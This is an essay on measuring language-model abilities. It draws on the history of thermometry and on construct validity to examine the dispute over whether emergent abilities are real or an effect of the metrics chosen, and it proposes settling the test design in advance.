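In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in very different ways. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, describes several of them. Jean Perrin studied the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge with drops of oil, and others used the glow of hot bodies or the blue of the sky. The methods relied on different theories but gave nearly the same number. Isaac argues that this is strong evidence of a real, stable quantity, since the agreement can't come from the assumptions of any one method. (It doesn't test the assumption that matter consists of particles, which all the methods shared.)

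Metrics for language models are often not fully independent of each other. The loss, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option are all calculated from the same token probabilities, so smooth curves on all three are not three independent pieces of evidence. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade both give no partial credit, so a jump under both may have a single cause.

Better evidence would come from measures with little in common. If the loss on arithmetic, the answers to word problems and the attention patterns inside the models all began to improve at about the same model size, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to a scoring rule. Such agreement could more easily show where an ability starts to appear than how sharply it rises, because changing a graph's scale changes the steepness of a curve but not where a flat stretch ends.

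### Forecasts of something people already accept

If developers could reliably use the loss of small models to predict when exact-match scores would rise, even someone who cared only about right answers would have a reason to track the loss. Such predictions have worked on some tasks and failed on others.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how Ruan and colleagues (2024) condensed the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks into three numbers per model. Using results from weaker models, they predicted how stronger ones would do on other tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. These predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training compute.

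A good forecast is evidence that a jump was predictable, but the jump can still be sharp. Judging metrics by their forecasts also requires choosing a score to forecast. Researchers who rank metrics by how well they forecast exact match have already decided that exact match is the score that counts. *Position* discusses a rival view, that performance in later use is the final test of any metric. People would still have to decide how to measure that performance. A company might judge a programming model by the share of its programs that run or by the hours it saves, and different metrics might forecast each.

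A variable can also predict an ability well without measuring it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading level because both increase with age. The number of parameters in a model helps predict its score on addition problems, but nobody would call that count a measure of the ability to add.

### A mechanism inside the model

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. In a language model, the attribute might be a mechanism for adding. Researchers could then check a metric by altering the mechanism and seeing whether the score changed. They have found such mechanisms for a few abilities, mostly in small networks.

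Suppose researchers identified the internal mechanism that a family of large models uses for addition. If the mechanism developed gradually with model size while exact-match accuracy jumped, Schaeffer and colleagues would have much stronger support than they do now for their claim that the jump comes from the metric. If the mechanism were absent at one size and complete at the next, a smooth edit-distance curve would have hidden a real change.

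But researchers would still have to decide how much of the mechanism counts as the ability. In the networks that learned modular addition, the method they ended up using was forming long before their answers to new problems improved. The ability grew gradually if it means having the method, but came suddenly if it means giving right answers. Researchers also recognize a mechanism for addition partly by its role in producing right answers, so they need a metric for answers first.

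### How thermometers came to agree

Physicists faced a similar circular problem in measuring temperature, and they made progress without an independent standard to start from. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids expand when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, instruments that showed which of two things was hotter but didn't give a number. Thermoscopes could then correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives only one reading. People could accept the correction because the instrument agreed with touch in most other cases.

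Putting numbers on a temperature scale required fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists early proposals, including melting butter, blood heat and the hottest water a hand could bear when held still.

Boiling water was a better choice, but its temperature wasn't steady either. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water when the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem in 1776. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air dissolved in its water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling.

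The committee recommended a standard air pressure, and Henry Cavendish advised holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. The steam's temperature proved much steadier. This was partly luck. Ordinary air nearly always contains dust, and John Aitken found around 1880 that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual temperature without condensing.

Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points of 0 and 100 degrees could disagree badly in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. A physicist would already need to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms.

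De Luc tried to avoid this by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he assumed would be exactly halfway between them in temperature. Mercury thermometers gave the closest reading to that value. But his calculation was valid only if each degree of warming took the same amount of heat, and John Dalton argued that it didn't.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, which Chang calls comparability. Thermometers of the same type should agree with one another. In his results, reproduced in NYU's notes, two mercury thermometers made of different glass read 354.0°C and 360.5°C when an air thermometer read 350°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures.

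His test needed little theory beyond the assumption that a thing has only one temperature at a time. It didn't prove that air expands evenly. It could also have been inconclusive, since several types of thermometer might have passed while disagreeing with one another, or none might have passed.

In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, people start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. In NYU's notes, Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on your glasses while wearing them. Chang thinks we can judge progress by qualities like consistency and precision, but not by how close it has come to the truth. Isaac is more optimistic, because whether independent methods converge on a precise number depends partly on what the world is like.

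The process can still go wrong. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured temperatures above the range of ordinary thermometers by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang points out that the methods of Wedgwood's critics were as poorly established as his own, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other" (quoted in NYU's notes).

People can also correct their instruments to fit a false theory. Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions at first conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law was true. The law was true, but the same approach could have protected a false one from contrary evidence. Someone convinced that models learn smoothly could likewise keep replacing metrics until every curve was smooth, and call each replacement an improvement.

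### Does AI testing have fixed points?

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI measurement as still lacking the formal foundations that measurement has in physics and psychology. But the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on questions with four options, and a perfect score roughly serve as fixed points, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer.

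On a multiple-choice test with four options, the expected scores of 25% for a model that knows nothing and 100% for one that knows everything are fixed points, but like the boiling point of water, they hold only under stated conditions. The first model will score about 0% if it doesn't reply with one of the letters, and the second will score below 100% if the answer key contains errors. Models with public weights could also serve as references, because anyone can run them on the same questions. But they would work more like a standard weight than a fixed point, since their scores don't show how much ability they represent.

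Metrics disagree between the ends of the scale, much as thermometers filled with different liquids did. For five-token answers with independent errors, the share of correct tokens and the share of completely correct answers agree at 0% and 100%, but when 75% of tokens are correct, only 24% of answers are. Regnault's test can't show which metric is better because the two measure different things, whereas his thermometers were all supposed to measure temperature.

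His test can still reveal weaknesses in each metric. If exact match measured a single ability to add, it should start to rise at about the same model size for short sums and long ones. It doesn't, so researchers should report exact match as a measure of adding numbers of a given length. Token edit distance can change when a different vocabulary divides the same digits into different tokens. The total log-probability of the correct answer depends much less on that division, which is a reason to prefer it regardless of whether its curve is smooth.

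The dispute over emergence has already gone through something like Chang's iteration. Continuous metrics revealed progress that exact match had missed, and a comparison with uniform guessing then cast doubt on whether some of that progress was real. Researchers used other metrics to find faults in each one, without first proving that any metric was right.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had no known values to check their tests against, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They instead assess construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, and should agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with a history quiz, their scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical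 ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these two checks to 56 benchmarks.

In a larger review, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmark designers justify their tests. They searched 46,114 conference papers and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
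|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Using exact matching for at least some scores | 81.3% |
| Using only exact matching | 40.7% |
| Using scores that give partial credit for answers close to a correct one | 20.9% |
| Reporting uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Giving evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The experts considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. People who disagree about what reasoning is will struggle to agree on when a model acquired it. The percentages are approximate, because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

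Most benchmarks rely at least partly on a type of metric that can make steady gains look sudden, and few report the uncertainty that would help readers tell a jump from noise. This makes false jumps more likely, though it doesn't show that any particular jump is false.

Bean and colleagues also recommend separately testing any skill that a task requires but isn't meant to measure. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, a model has to understand the text, reason about it and do the arithmetic. If its score jumps, any of the three may have improved. Checking whether models can use the required answer format would also help explain jumps on multiple-choice tests.

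We can't use construct validity to choose between exact match and partial credit until someone has defined the ability being measured. Bean and colleagues ask designers to justify their metric by their definition, so people must again argue about what the measure is for. The psychologist Joel Michell objects more fundamentally that psychologists assume mental attributes come in amounts without seriously testing whether they do. If "ability to add" is only a ranking of models, and not an amount that each model has, there is no fact about whether it grows evenly.

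### Separating size, ability and error

Kearns tries to estimate abilities from many benchmark scores at once. In the structured capabilities model, a model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with room for error at both steps. In slightly simplified form,

$$f_{jk} = w_k \ln n_j + u_{jk}, \qquad \ln\frac{B_{ij}-c_i}{1-B_{ij}} = a_i + \sum_k L_{ik} f_{jk} + e_{ij}$$

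$n_j$ is the number of parameters in model $j$, and $f_{jk}$ is the model's level of ability $k$. $B_{ij}$ is its score on task $i$, and $c_i$ is the score from guessing. $L_{ik}$ is how much task $i$ depends on ability $k$, $w_k$ is how strongly ability $k$ depends on size, and $a_i$ is a constant for task $i$. The terms $u$ and $e$ are residuals.

Kearns fitted this to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. To test it, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20%.

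| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.561 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.473 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |

Both methods that estimate abilities clearly beat size alone. The advantage of Kearns's model over Ruan and colleagues' method is much less certain. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average difference came from a single task. Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but 19 coin tosses would give at least 12 heads about 18% of the time.

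The claim to have separated ability from size is also weaker than it looks. When Kearns used an ordinary statistical model, a single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common, and Kearns interprets this factor as a stand-in for size. In the structured model, which includes size, the largest factor explains only 41%. But the figure is also 41% in a version that applies the same logarithmic transformation to the scores and has no information about size. The drop therefore seems to come from the transformation rather than from including size.

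The three main abilities Kearns found begin to rise at different model sizes. The last, which matters most for tasks with several steps, rises most steeply and appears mostly in the largest models. That resembles emergence, but the steep rise may still come from the scoring. The method can't settle the dispute because every score in its data is a multiple-choice grade, which is one of the disputed metrics.

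### Theories built into tests

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that every benchmark contains a theory of the ability it tests. Developers then build models that do well on the benchmark, people treat a high score as the ability itself, and the ability's name gradually comes to mean whatever the test can detect. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, but the ability it was meant to measure stays the same. In Kalaitzidis's account, the idea of the ability changes too.

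The main example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn on their own. They would compare how many attempts a machine and a person need to learn a new task, and how many hours of language a machine and a child need to hear. Kalaitzidis objects that a machine could match the human figures without learning in the way the proposal describes. A better test would be to cut off the feedback the machine gets from its surroundings and check whether its learning suffers.

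The general method is to state the ability, work out what it requires, and ask whether a system that lacks the ability could pass the test. Exact match treats addition as producing a whole correct answer, so a model that had memorized every sum would pass. A model can raise its score on token edit distance by getting only some parts of the answer right, because that metric treats addition as a collection of parts.

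Kalaitzidis's method requires a claim about how an ability works inside the system, but most people who say that a model can add are making no such claim. No one has yet shown that tests designed this way predict behaviour in new situations better than ordinary benchmarks do, and Kalaitzidis accepts that the method should be kept only if they do.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

People can state the theory they are using even if others don't share it. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) proposes a short form that records how a benchmark defines an ability, which parts of that ability it tests, and what conclusions its results can support. *Position* recommends repeating an evaluation under other plausible theories to see whether the conclusions change. Both sides in the emergence dispute could go further and state, before anyone runs a test, which results would count against their view.

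For three-digit addition, they might agree on something like this:

| To settle beforehand | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | Giving the complete sum of two random three-digit numbers |
| Claim in dispute | Whether models acquire the ability suddenly as they grow |
| Metrics | Exact match, loss on the correct answer, and accuracy on each digit |
| Models | Ten sizes, each twice the last, with the same training data and five random seeds per size |
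| Questions | 10,000 new problems, which keeps the sampling error on exact match to half a percentage point or less |
| Forecast | Each side predicts the results of the three largest sizes from the seven smaller ones |

They should also try each metric on artificial answers from two imaginary families of models, one that improves steadily and one that improves suddenly. A metric that gives the same kind of curve for both can't help decide the question, and they could drop it before seeing any real results. Collins's objection to calibration still applies, since real models may not improve like either imaginary family, but making the choice this early would prevent anyone from choosing a metric because of the answer it gave.

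The view that improvement is gradual would be wrong if, for most seeds, the loss fell far more over one doubling in size than over any other, say five times as much. The view that it is sudden would be wrong if the loss followed its earlier trend at every size and the forecasts of exact match were within five percentage points of the measured scores. If the loss began to fall faster but no single doubling stood out, both views would be wrong in their strong forms. GPT-3's published scores suggest this kind of change, though a jump could have occurred in the gap in size before its largest model.

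Fifty training runs are affordable only for fairly small models, so for the largest ones the two sides would have to accept fewer seeds and a less certain answer.

The two sides might also disagree on which metric counts. They could then separately test the claims that correct answers suddenly become common and that the loss falls steadily. If they do agree on a metric and the losing side later reinterprets the result, others can compare the new interpretation with what that side wrote before the test.
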